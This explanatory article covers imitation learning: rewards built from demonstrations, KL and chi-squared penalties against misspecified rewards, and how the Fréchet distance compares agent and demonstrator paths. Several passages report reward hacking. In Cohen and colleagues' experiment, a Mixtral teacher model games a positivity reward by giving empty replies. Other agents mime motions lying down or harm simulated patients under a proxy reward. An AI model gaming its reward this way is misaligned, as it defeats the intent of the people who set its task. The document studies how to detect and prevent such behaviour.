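Sutton opposes starting from imitation at all. In the interview with Patel, he says that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, and he speculates that researchers become attached to it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

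One of Liu and colleagues' experiments bears on his worry. They ran reinforcement learning on the robot arm twice, once from the original model and once after a warm-up on 140 demonstrations. The warm-up roughly halved the number of steps needed. With enough practice both versions ended with comparable rewards, so there was no sign in this case that the demonstrations held the robot back.

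## The case for combining demonstrations with a reward

A designer can use demonstrations and a reward in the same training run. The argument for combining them is that the task reward defines success, while the demonstrations define an acceptable way of succeeding. Researchers combine them by computing a reward from the demonstrations, penalising the agent for departing from a model trained to imitate them, or restricting the agent to actions that people take.

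### Tracking a recorded motion

Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy short clips of movement, such as a walk, a backflip or a baseball pitch. The clips contain body poses but no actions, so behavioural cloning could not use them. Instead, the character practises by reinforcement learning, and at every step the program compares its pose with the pose in the clip at the same moment. The reward is

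r = 0.7 × r(imitation) + 0.3 × r(task).

The imitation part is a tracking reward, a weighted sum of four terms. Joint angles have a weight of 0.65, the positions of the hands and feet 0.15, and joint speeds and the body's centre of mass 0.1 each. Every term has the form exp(−k × squared error), so it equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. For hands and feet, k is 40 and the error is in metres. One hand 10 centimetres out of place lowers that term to 0.67, and one 30 centimetres out lowers it to 0.03. Beyond that distance, the term hardly changes, so it gives the character little guidance on how to return to the demonstrated motion.

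To see what each part of the reward contributed, Peng and colleagues trained policies with both parts and with each alone, then ran 100 trials of each. These were the success rates, in per cent:

| Task | Both rewards | Tracking only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a target with a spinning kick | 99 | 19 | 55 |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75 | 5 | 93 |

Tracking the clip alone did badly because the target moved between trials while the clip stayed the same. The throwing task is probably the clearest small example of what combining a clip with a task reward can do. The task reward alone gave the highest success rate, but the character ran at the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Adding the clip lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points, but the character threw the ball.

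The combined reward also let characters adapt a clip to new surroundings. One character, trained on a clip of somebody landing on flat ground, learned to jump down from a two-metre ledge. Another learned to turn corners on a winding beam, although its clip showed only walking straight ahead.

A tracking reward also has loopholes. Peng and colleagues normally started each practice episode at a random point in the clip, so that the character experienced the middle of a backflip before it could jump into one. Without these random starts, it learned a small backward hop and stayed upright throughout. The hop scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the character trained with random starts scored 0.79. The team also ended an episode when the character's head or torso touched the ground, because otherwise some characters fell over and mimed the motion lying down.

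Nor does tracking save much practice. Most skills took between 40 and 110 million steps, often several days of training each.

### Learning the reward with a discriminator

A tracking reward needs a clip synchronized with the agent. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which removes this requirement by comparing the agent's occupancy measure with the demonstrator's. An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, usually with less weight on later steps.

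The comparison uses a second neural network, the discriminator. For any state s and action a, it gives a number D(s,a) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the agent and not the demonstrator. Training looks for a policy π that makes the following expression small, while the discriminator's training makes it large:

E_agent[log D(s,a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π).

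The two averages run over the agent's pairs and the recorded pairs. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one task. The procedure is a loop:

1. The agent plays under its current policy, and the program stores the state-action pairs.
2. A training step raises D on the agent's pairs and lowers it on the recorded ones.
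3. A reinforcement learning step improves the policy, with −log D(s,a) as the reward.
4. The loop starts again with the new policy.

Suppose the agent waits at the closed door, which the designer never did. The discriminator's output D soon rises to perhaps 0.95 for waiting, so each step of it earns 0.05. Walking towards the button looks more like the recordings, so if D is 0.4 there, each step earns 0.92. As the agent improves, its pairs become harder to separate from the designer's. If the two sets matched exactly, the best discriminator would output one half everywhere and the reward would no longer favour any action.

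With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies they had trained on the true reward. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every number of recordings tried, while behavioural cloning never got beyond 60%. Cloning did better than GAIL on a simple arm-reaching task. Although GAIL needed few recordings, it took about as many practice steps as the demonstrator had needed to learn from the true reward.

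### Measuring distance between distributions

A discriminator can separate two sets of states perfectly without measuring how far apart they are. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, which does measure this. If each of the agent's T state-action pairs is a pile of earth weighing 1/T, and each of the N recorded pairs is a hole with room for 1/N, the Wasserstein distance is the least work, measured as weight times distance, needed to fill all the holes.

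Finding the cheapest plan requires the whole rollout, but an agent learns more easily if it gets a reward at every step. Dadashi and colleagues therefore move each new pile straight away to the nearest hole that still has room. If c is the cost of that move, the reward is

r = 5 exp(−5Tc/√d),

where d is the number of dimensions that describe a state and an action. The total cost of these hasty moves can't be lower than the true distance, and in the experiments it was close to it.

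When the rollout and the recording have the same length, the method pairs each step with the nearest unused recorded step and crosses that one off. Suppose the designer's recorded positions are 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and the agent stands still at 1 metre for three steps. The first step matches exactly, but the second is 1 metre from the nearest unused position and the third is 2 metres away, so the agent cannot keep collecting the full reward by staying in one spot. When the researchers stopped crossing off used steps, performance fell significantly on three of six tasks.

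Dadashi and colleagues used the method to teach a simulated humanoid to run from a single demonstration, of which they kept only every twentieth step. They report that no earlier method had done this. They also used video of 25 human demonstrations to train a simulated hand to open a door, with the door in a different place each time. The hand learned to open it consistently, whereas a reward tied to one clip's timing would work poorly with such changes.

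The designer still has to define what "near" means, so choosing a distance partly replaces writing a reward. The standard version scales each dimension by how much it varies in the demonstrations. Without this scaling, performance dropped significantly in every environment but one.

*Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime* (Dadashi and Hussenot, 2020) points out that the same distance can also evaluate any imitation method when the true reward is unknown. Sestini and colleagues used the Fréchet distance for a similar purpose.

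### Choosing a demonstration-based reward

| Reward | What it compares | What the designer still chooses | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The agent's pose and the recorded pose at the same moment | Features of the pose and their weights | Little freedom to change the timing or the route |
| Discriminator | How often states and actions occur | The network and its inputs | Unstable training and uninformative rewards |
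| Transport distance | How often states and actions occur, and how far apart they are | The measure of distance | Poor results if the distance is badly scaled |

Li and colleagues recommend tracking when the agent must reproduce a motion in detail. They consider discriminators better suited to large, unsorted collections of movement, or to tasks where the agent must depart from the recording. Later discriminator methods typically compare snippets of two to eight frames, so they don't require aligning whole clips.

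Discriminators have two well-known problems. The first is saturation. Early in training, the agent's movements can be so unlike the recordings that the discriminator confidently identifies all of them as the agent's, so small improvements earn almost no extra reward. The second is mode collapse, in which the agent may settle on a few movements that pass as human and ignore the rest of the recorded ones.

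Li and colleagues also argue that a designer who uses a discriminator still has to choose features and weights, because somebody selects the discriminator's inputs and the scale of each input affects how much it counts. They think both kinds of method can work with large collections of movements if the system represents the movements well, for example by placing similar ones close together in a learned space.

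Saturation may explain part of a recent result. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on one seven-second clip of walking, with no separate reward for moving forward. They compared a discriminator reward called AMP, a simple transport reward and their own method. These were the walking speeds after 50 million steps, in metres per second:

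| Reward | Episodes start from poses in the clip | Episodes start from a fixed pose |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator (AMP) | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Simple transport | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flow-matched | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The simple transport reward averages the recorded frames that best match the robot's recent movement and rewards closeness to that average. But when a frame with the left leg swinging forward is averaged with one with the right leg swinging forward, the leg movements nearly cancel out. This removed almost 90% of the leg speed from the target, and the robot learned to stand still.

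The new method also pairs the robot's movements with recorded ones, but it trains a network on the straight paths between the two. The network's score should then rise along each path from the robot's current movement to the recorded one, even where there is no data from either.

From the fixed pose, this robot fell in 129 of 1,024 trials, while the other two never fell because they barely moved. The results make a good case against averaging, but they are weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods, because Zou and colleagues trained each method only once, in simulation, and did not test Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning.

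### A penalty for departing from an imitator

Demonstrations can also restrain an agent that learns from an ordinary task reward. The developer first trains an imitator, ρ, on the recordings, and then trains a policy π to maximise

E[total reward] − β KL(π ‖ ρ),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. In a single state it is

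KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)),

summed over the actions. It is zero if the agent and the imitator choose with the same probabilities. An agent that always takes an action the imitator takes 1% of the time has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the imitator never takes the action, the divergence is infinite.

The penalty discourages unusual behaviour, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to ρ(a) × exp(r(a)/β). Suppose the imitator would use a certain exploit once in a thousand attempts, and the exploit earns 10 points more than anything else. The agent then uses the exploit 13% of the time with β = 2 and 96% of the time with β = 1.

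Developers of language models have commonly used this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the model from supervised fine-tuning as the imitator. They hope the final model will give better answers without drifting into text that scores well but that no person would write.

### How the penalty can fail

The penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, which only approximates the demonstrator. Suppose a person would never jump off a certain ledge, but the imitator is uncertain and gives the jump a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

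Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this gap can be serious even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator is a Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight toward programs that predict the recorded actions well.

Suppose one program describes the demonstrator correctly, and a second adds an instruction to do whatever maximises the reward after a certain event that has never happened. Both predict the recordings equally well, so the existing data can't favour the correct one. The second program has less weight only because it is longer. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the second program has about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first's weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the second program for a total penalty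 of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

More recordings help very little. They rule out events that have now happened, but simple new events keep turning up, and the instruction needed to describe the next one lengthens extraordinarily slowly. The agent may therefore be able to maximise a flawed reward for a modest penalty, even though the people it was meant to resemble would never behave that way.

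No computer can run this ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student. The teacher's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, scored from 0 to 1 by a separate program. A fixed penalty for diverging from the original Mixtral was hard to tune, since the agent either ignored it or learned nothing. The researchers instead built a policy whose total divergence from the original could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

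With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also dropped the blank lines between turns, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With 10 nats, the teacher could not keep its replies empty throughout, though it used most of its allowance to do so as far as it could. The first few turns used the most nats, and continuing the pattern after that took few.

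A divergence of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour the imitator would produce once in 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral's teaching over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

The experiment supports the part of the theory that says switching to simple behaviour can add little to the penalty. It does not test the claim that the best ways of maximising a reward are simple, and a silent teacher is much less serious than a catastrophe. Still, it gives a good reason not to judge the penalty by its average per word, because in longer conversations with the same total penalty allowance, that average fell but silent replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues themselves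 propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

### Limiting the states the agent visits

Small changes in action can also add up to a large change in outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a program that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. Its written reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so at each step it gives slightly less than a reference policy does, and the patients' glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

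Their remedy is to penalise differences in the states that the two policies visit. They assume that the written reward has a correlation r with the true one while the reference policy is in control. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when cars drive as people do. The proxy fails when self-driving cars learn to block the motorway's entry ramps, which keeps motorway traffic moving fast.

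The objective is

written reward − λ√χ²(μ ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the written reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of μ/μ_ref − 1 over the agent's own states and actions. A written reward that tracks the true one more closely allows a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the written reward improves by more than the penalty, the true reward improves too.

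The χ² divergence penalizes visits to states that are rare under the reference policy much more heavily than KL does. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its time in states where the reference policy spends 0.1%. Those states add about 0.5 to the KL divergence and 10 to χ². If the reference policy spends only 0.001% of its time there, the figures are 0.9 and 1,000. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies by training a discriminator to tell the policies apart, much as in GAIL.

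The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, as the median of five training runs. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
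| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did far worse than the reference policy everywhere. A KL penalty on actions prevented this but improved little on the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tests. The penalty on states achieved most of the possible improvement in the glucose test but only a small part of it in the pandemic test. In a separate test with a chatbot, where penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions, χ² did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, from a starting point of 16.37).

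For each method, these figures use the penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues found gave the highest true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward can't choose the strength this way, and doesn't know r either. However, the penalties on states also worked over a wider range of strengths, so the designer relies less on luck when choosing one.

Limiting states would not fully answer Cohen and colleagues' objection if the reference policy were itself an imitator. A habit that the imitator would show in one conversation out of 22,000 incurs a penalty of 10 nats under KL and about 148 under the square root of χ², so the new penalty is harder to outweigh. But it still depends on the imitator's probabilities, so it cannot help much if the imitator assigns the wrong behaviour a fairly high probability.

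### Restricting the agent to human-like actions

A stricter approach prevents the agent from taking actions unlike a human's. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut human demonstrations into overlapping sequences of nine actions. A neural network sorts these into a limited set of typical sequences, called a codebook. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to learn which entry to pick in each state, and the network turns that entry into nine actions suited to the state. The agent can therefore pursue the reward only with movements that resemble recorded ones.

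Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen or move a ball, with 25 human demonstrations per task. They added the codebook to three reinforcement learning algorithms. To measure similarity, they used dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths in order and adds up the gaps. On their scale, 1 means as close to the human recordings as these are to one another, and 0 means no closer than a randomly acting agent. The averages over the four tasks were:

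| Method | Similarity of states | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.16 | 11% |
| IQL | 0.21 | 14% |
| IQL with codebook | 0.63 | 39% |
| SAC | −0.49 | 19% |
| SAC with codebook | 0.56 | 28% |
| RLPD | 0.10 | 68% |
| RLPD with codebook | 0.56 | 52% |

The codebook made all three algorithms more human-like and helped the two weaker ones succeed more often, but it lowered the success rate of RLPD, the strongest. Most of that loss came from hammering, where success fell from 100% to 56%, and from twirling the pen, where it fell from 62% to 42%. Success at opening the door fell only from 96% to 93%.

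The researchers also showed 19 people pairs of videos and asked them to pick the one performed by a human. The participants picked RLPD with the codebook over the real human 39% of the time, compared with 24% for RLPD alone. An agent that nobody could tell from a person would score 50%. In the door task, RLPD alone pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. With the codebook, the hand gripped the handle, turned it and pulled.

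A game tester might accept a lower success rate to get that kind of behaviour, since an agent that opens doors in a way no player would is a poor guide to what players will experience. The restriction would be less suitable for a designer looking for exploits, because it excludes some of the odd movements that might reveal them.

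## What the Fréchet distance measures and how it is computed

The Fréchet distance compares two paths without fixing in advance which moments are matched. A designer who has trained an agent on demonstrations can use it to measure how closely the agent's rollouts follow the demonstrated path. Comparing a rollout with the demonstration step by step works badly because people and agents rarely move at the same pace. If the agent hesitates for a second at the start, every later comparison is a second out, even if the agent then follows the demonstrated route exactly.

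The Fréchet distance is usually explained by picturing a person walking a dog on a leash. The person follows one path and the dog follows another. Each may speed up, slow down or stop, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both get from start to finish. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the measure to the 1906 doctoral thesis of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. The dog-walking illustration came much later. The computer scientists Helmut Alt and Michael Godau at least popularised it in the 1990s, when they worked out how to compute the distance.

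### The continuous and discrete definitions

Let f and g be the two paths, and let d be the straight-line distance between two points. The Fréchet distance is

F(f, g) = inf over α, β of max over t of d(f(α(t)), g(β(t))).

Here t is time, running from 0 to 1. The function α gives the person's position along f at each moment, and β gives the dog's position along g. Both functions are continuous, never decrease and cover the whole path, so neither walker jumps, turns back or skips part of the path. For a given pair of walks, the maximum over t is the leash length they need. The infimum over all pairs of walks is the smallest length they can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Constant Approximation of Fréchet Distance in Near-Linear Time* that some pair always reaches it when the paths are made of straight segments.

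A game or a robot records a list of positions, not a continuous curve. Eiter and Mannila (1994), in *Computing Discrete Fréchet Distance*, therefore defined a version that uses only the recorded points, as if the person and the dog hopped from one to the next. A coupling is a list of pairs, each with one point from each path. It starts with the two first points and ends with the two last ones, and from each pair to the next, one or both paths advance by a single point. Each coupling has a largest gap between paired points, and the discrete Fréchet distance is the smallest of these largest gaps over all possible couplings.

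Two paths of four points have 63 possible couplings, and two paths of ten points have nearly 1.5 million, so trying them all soon becomes hopeless. Eiter and Mannila's algorithm avoids this with a table. Write d(i,j) for the gap between point i of one path and point j of the other, and c(i,j) for the discrete Fréchet distance between the first i points of the one and the first j points of the other. Then

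c(i,j) = max(d(i,j), min(c(i−1,j), c(i,j−1), c(i−1,j−1))).

Every coupling of these shortened paths ends with the pair (i,j), so the leash must be at least d(i,j) long. Just before that pair, one or both paths were one point further back, which gives three possibilities, and the formula takes the one that needs the shortest leash. In the first row and column, only one path can advance, so each entry is the largest gap so far. The entry in the last corner is the distance between the full paths.

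### Two agents and two rankings

Suppose a designer walks in a straight line through the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0), measured in metres. Agent A does the same but passes through (1,1) instead of (1,0). Agent B runs half a metre to the side throughout, from (0,0.5) to (3,0.5). These are the gaps between the designer's points and agent A's:

| Designer | A at (0,0) | A at (1,1) | A at (2,0) | A at (3,0) |
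|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2,0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| (3,0) | 3 | 2.24 | 1 | 0 |

The recursion turns them into the following table of c(i,j):

| Designer | A at (0,0) | A at (1,1) | A at (2,0) | A at (3,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 3 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (2,0) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| (3,0) | 3 | 2.24 | 1 | 1 |

For the second entry in the second row, the gap is 1 and the smallest neighbour is the 0 above and to the left, so the entry is the larger of the two, 1. In the third entry of the third row, the designer and the agent are at the same spot, so the gap is 0. But every way of getting there includes a gap of at least 1, so the entry is 1. The same happens in the last corner, so the discrete Fréchet distance is 1 metre. The continuous distance is also 1 metre, because the point (1,1) is a metre from the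 nearest point of the designer's path.

For agent B, pairing each point with the designer's point beside it gives four gaps of 0.5. No point on B's path is closer than 0.5 to the designer's path, so both versions of the Fréchet distance equal 0.5. B is the better imitator by this measure.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) uses the same couplings but adds up the gaps instead of taking the largest. Its recursion is the one above with addition in place of the outer maximum:

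D(i,j) = d(i,j) + min(D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1)).

Agent A's best coupling pairs the points in order and has gaps of 0, 1, 0 and 0, so its DTW distance is 1. Agent B's best coupling has four gaps of 0.5, so its DTW distance is 2, which makes A the better imitator by DTW.

The rankings differ because A makes one large error and B makes a small one all the time. The maximum does not depend on how long an error lasts, while in a sum many small errors can outweigh a large one. The maximum gives the more useful ranking in a level with a drop 80 centimetres to the side of the designer's route, because A falls and B does not. The sum is more useful if the designer walked along a narrow beam, because B is never on it.

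A sum also depends on how often the game records positions. If it records twice as often, at every half metre, A's DTW distance rises from 1 to 2 and B's from 2 to 3.5, although neither agent has changed its route. The Fréchet distances stay at 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Dividing the DTW total by the number of pairs removes most of this effect but still ranks A ahead of B.

### Why the order of the points counts

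The Hausdorff distance, a simpler measure, treats each path as an unordered set of points. It is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

Suppose the designer walks along a corridor 3 metres long, and the game records positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent runs to the far end, back to the start and to the far end again, and the game records 0, 3, 0 and 3. Both paths cover the whole corridor, so the Hausdorff distance between them is 0, yet the agent travels three times as far and spends a third of the trip going the wrong way.

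The continuous Fréchet distance is 1.5. When the agent first reaches the far end, the designer is at some position x in the corridor, so the gap is 3 − x. When the agent is back at the start, the designer is at x or further on, so the gap is at least x. The larger of 3 − x and x is always at least 1.5. A leash of 1.5 metres is enough if the designer waits in the middle while the agent runs back.

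The discrete distance is 2, because the designer has no recorded position in the middle. Waiting at 1 leaves a gap of 2 when the agent is at the far end, and waiting at 2 leaves a gap of 2 when the agent is back at the start. Moving from 1 to 2 in between does not reduce the distance either.

Eiter and Mannila proved that the two versions always stand in this relation:

continuous distance ≤ discrete distance ≤ continuous distance + longest step,

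where the longest step is the greatest distance between neighbouring points on either path. The left half holds because any coupling can serve as a plan for a continuous walk. Between one pair and the next, the person and the dog move in straight lines or stand still, so the leash is never longer than at one of the two pairs. For the right half, take the best continuous walk and record a pair whenever the person or the dog reaches a new point. Whoever is between points at that moment goes back to the last one passed, which lengthens the leash by at most one step.

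In the corridor the longest step is 3, so by the theorem the discrete distance could have been as high as 4.5. Recording one more position for the designer, at 1.5, would make the two versions equal. In practice the difference is easy to keep small. If a character runs at 5 metres a second and the game stores its position 20 times a second, the steps are 25 centimetres long, and the discrete distance is at most 25 centimetres too high.

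Recordings made at different rates need more care. The documentation of curvesimilarities, a Python library that computes both versions, gives an example with two parallel paths a distance of 1 apart. One path has points at its ends and its middle, and the other has points only at its ends. The continuous distance is 1, but the discrete distance is about 1.12 because the middle point has no point directly opposite it.

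These are the values for all three agents, with the paths as continuous lines for the Hausdorff distance:

| Measure | Agent A (one detour) | Agent B (to the side) | Corridor agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fréchet, continuous | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fréchet, discrete | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| DTW | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Hausdorff distance is never larger than the Fréchet distance, and it can be much smaller when two curves pass through the same points in a different order. MathWorld's *Fréchet Distance* gives the example of a segment of length 1 and the same segment walked backwards, which have a Hausdorff distance of 0 and a Fréchet distance of 1. Because the Hausdorff distance ignores order, it would be a poor choice for a designer whose agent has to visit the button before the door.

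### Properties that matter for imitation

The Fréchet distance does not depend on speed. According to Wu, Fréchet originally counted two curves as the same if they contain the same points in the same order, regardless of the speed of travel along them. An agent that follows the designer's route at half the pace, or stops for a minute on the way, therefore has a distance of 0.

DTW tolerates pauses only where the agent is on the route. If agent A waits at (1,1) for ten more steps, its Fréchet distance is still 1, but its DTW distance rises from 1 to 11. Akitaya, Canto de Almeida and colleagues used both measures in *Classifying Human Movement Using Discrete Fréchet and DTW Distances*, partly because they tolerate differences in speed. They wanted to recognise shoulder movements from a motion sensor so that people with impaired hands could control assistive devices, and the same movement can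 vary in duration.

When timing matters, for example when the agent has to pass a moving platform, a designer can add time to the position as another coordinate, but then has to decide how many metres should count the same as a second of delay. The tracking rewards in *DeepMimic* compare poses at the same moment, so they don't need this conversion, but they are strict about timing.

The Fréchet distance depends only on the worst deviation. An agent that passes through (1,1) like A but is 0.9 metres off the route at the other three points has a Fréchet distance of 1, the same as A's, although A is on the route at those points. DTW gives 1 for A and 3.7 for this agent. *On computing the (exact) Fréchet distance with a frog* (2025) points out that the best matching can also be "lazy". Once one pair has forced a long leash, the dog can stand still while the person walks on, even where a closer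 match was available. A picture of the matching may therefore show large gaps where the agent followed the route well. Splitting the matching at its longest gap and making each part as tight as possible in turn fixes this.

Akitaya and colleagues recorded one person moving a shoulder forward, up or back, and assigned each new movement to the class whose typical curve was nearest. The Fréchet distance and dynamic time warping (DTW) both classified every test movement correctly, but DTW separated the classes more clearly. One upward movement had a Fréchet distance of 0.0661 from the typical upward curve and 0.0663 from the typical backward one. Its DTW distances from the same curves were 2.93 and 4.22. With a single participant and three simple movements, the experiment was only a proof of concept.

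Every coupling pairs the first points of the two paths with each other and the last points with each other, so the Fréchet distance can't be smaller than the gap at either end. An agent that follows the designer perfectly and then wanders 10 metres past the goal has a distance of at least 10. One that stops at the closed door, 2 metres short of the goal, has a distance of at least 2. It therefore makes sense to cut both recordings at the same event, such as reaching the goal. Akitaya and colleagues had a similar problem with starting points because their sensor's readings seemed to drift between movements, so they shifted every movement to begin at the same point. In a game level, this would be a mistake if the agent really did start in the wrong place.

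A recording glitch affects the Fréchet distance as much as a real error of the same size. If a glitch puts the agent 50 metres away for one recorded step, the distance is about 50, however closely the other 299 steps match. The glitch also adds 50 to a DTW total, but only 0.17 to an average over 300 pairs. When a Fréchet distance is surprisingly large, the recordings behind it are worth checking, and a median over several rollouts is safer than a mean.

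A Fréchet distance is easy to interpret because it has the same units as the space. A distance of 0.5 metres means that the two paths can be matched in order, from start to finish, so that the agent is never more than half a metre from the designer. A DTW total of 2 metres guarantees much less about any particular moment. This advantage disappears when the points combine different quantities, such as position and camera angle, because someone must then decide how many degrees count as much as a metre.

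Straight-line distance can mislead in a level with walls. If only a thin wall separates two parallel corridors, an agent in the wrong corridor would appear close to the designer. The definition works equally well with walking distance around the walls. *The Geodesic Fréchet Distance Between Two Curves Bounding a Simple Polygon* (2025) reports that, for paths inside a single outline without holes, this change does not fundamentally change how hard the distance is to compute.

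The Fréchet distance also obeys the triangle inequality. If an agent's path is within 1 metre of one designer's path, and that path is within 2 metres of a colleague's, the agent's path must be within 3 metres of the colleague's. DTW can violate this inequality. Suppose recording A has the single position 0, recording B has the single position 1, and recording C has position 1 three times. The DTW distance is 1 between A and B and 0 between B and C, but 3 between A and C.

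### The algorithms

Fréchet remarked that computing his distance "would certainly be very difficult in general", in Wu's translation. He was interested in the general theory, so the existence of a suitable distance mattered more to him than its value.

For recorded points, the table above is enough to compute the Fréchet distance. With p points on one path and q on the other, the table has pq entries, each of which takes a few operations, so the running time is proportional to pq, written O(pq). Two recordings of 300 steps each need 90,000 entries, which a computer can fill in a fraction of a second. DTW takes the same amount of work.

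The continuous distance is harder because the person and the dog can be anywhere along their paths. Alt and Godau replaced the question "how long must the leash be?" with an easier one, whether a leash of a given length ε is long enough. Wu explains their method, which uses a free-space diagram:

1. Draw a rectangle in which the horizontal position stands for a place on the person's path and the vertical position for a place on the dog's.
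2. Mark a point of the rectangle as free if the two places are at most ε apart.
3. Look for a route through the free points from the bottom left corner to the top right corner that never goes left or down. If there is one, the leash is long enough, because the route describes how both can walk.

The rectangle divides into cells, one for each pair of straight segments. Within a cell, the free region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The algorithm can therefore use the parts of a cell's left and bottom sides that a route can reach to work out which parts of the top and right sides it can reach, in a fixed number of operations. Going through all the cells takes O(pq) time.

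In the corridor example, a leash of 1 metre fails this test. When the agent first reaches the far end, the designer has to be between 2 and 3 metres from the start. When the agent is back at the start, the designer has to be between 0 and 1 metres from it, and could get there only by walking backwards. The two ranges widen as the leash gets longer, and they meet when it is 1.5 metres long.

The shortest sufficient leash is always one of a limited number of critical lengths. It may be the gap between the two starting points or the two end points, the distance from a point on one path to a segment of the other, or, as in the corridor, the length at which the person no longer has to turn back. Alt and Godau showed how to search these lengths without testing them all, for a total running time of O(pq log(pq)). The library curvesimilarities follows their method but finishes the search by repeatedly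 halving an interval until the answer is precise enough.

### Whether anyone can compute it much faster

For two paths of n points each, both algorithms take roughly n² time, so recordings ten times as long need about a hundred times as much work. In *Why walking the dog takes time*, Bringmann (2014) proved that this can't be improved much if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true. No algorithm could then compute either version of the Fréchet distance in strongly subquadratic time, meaning n^(2−δ) for some fixed δ above zero. SETH is about finding true-or-false values for N variables that satisfy every clause in a logical formula. Roughly, it is the conjecture that when the clauses are long enough, no method is substantially faster than trying all 2^N combinations.

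The Orthogonal Vectors problem links formulas to paths. Given two lists of n vectors of 0s and 1s, the task is to find one vector from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. A formula is converted into this problem by splitting its N variables into two halves and listing all 2^(N/2) ways of setting each half. Each setting becomes a vector with a 1 for every clause it leaves unsatisfied. If a vector from one list shares no 1 with a vector from the other, their two settings together satisfy every clause.

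The proof next builds two curves from the lists so that their Fréchet distance is small only if a suitable pair exists. The curves have about n = 2^(N/2) points. Comparing them in time n^(2−δ) would solve the formula in about 2^(N(1−δ/2)) steps, which SETH rules out.

In October 2026, SETH turned out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that, for clauses of any fixed length, count the solutions of a formula in time 2^(o(N)), as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of N. OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and by late November Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, could report a simpler refutation of the same kind. (ETH, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is a weaker assumption than SETH, and it fails too.)

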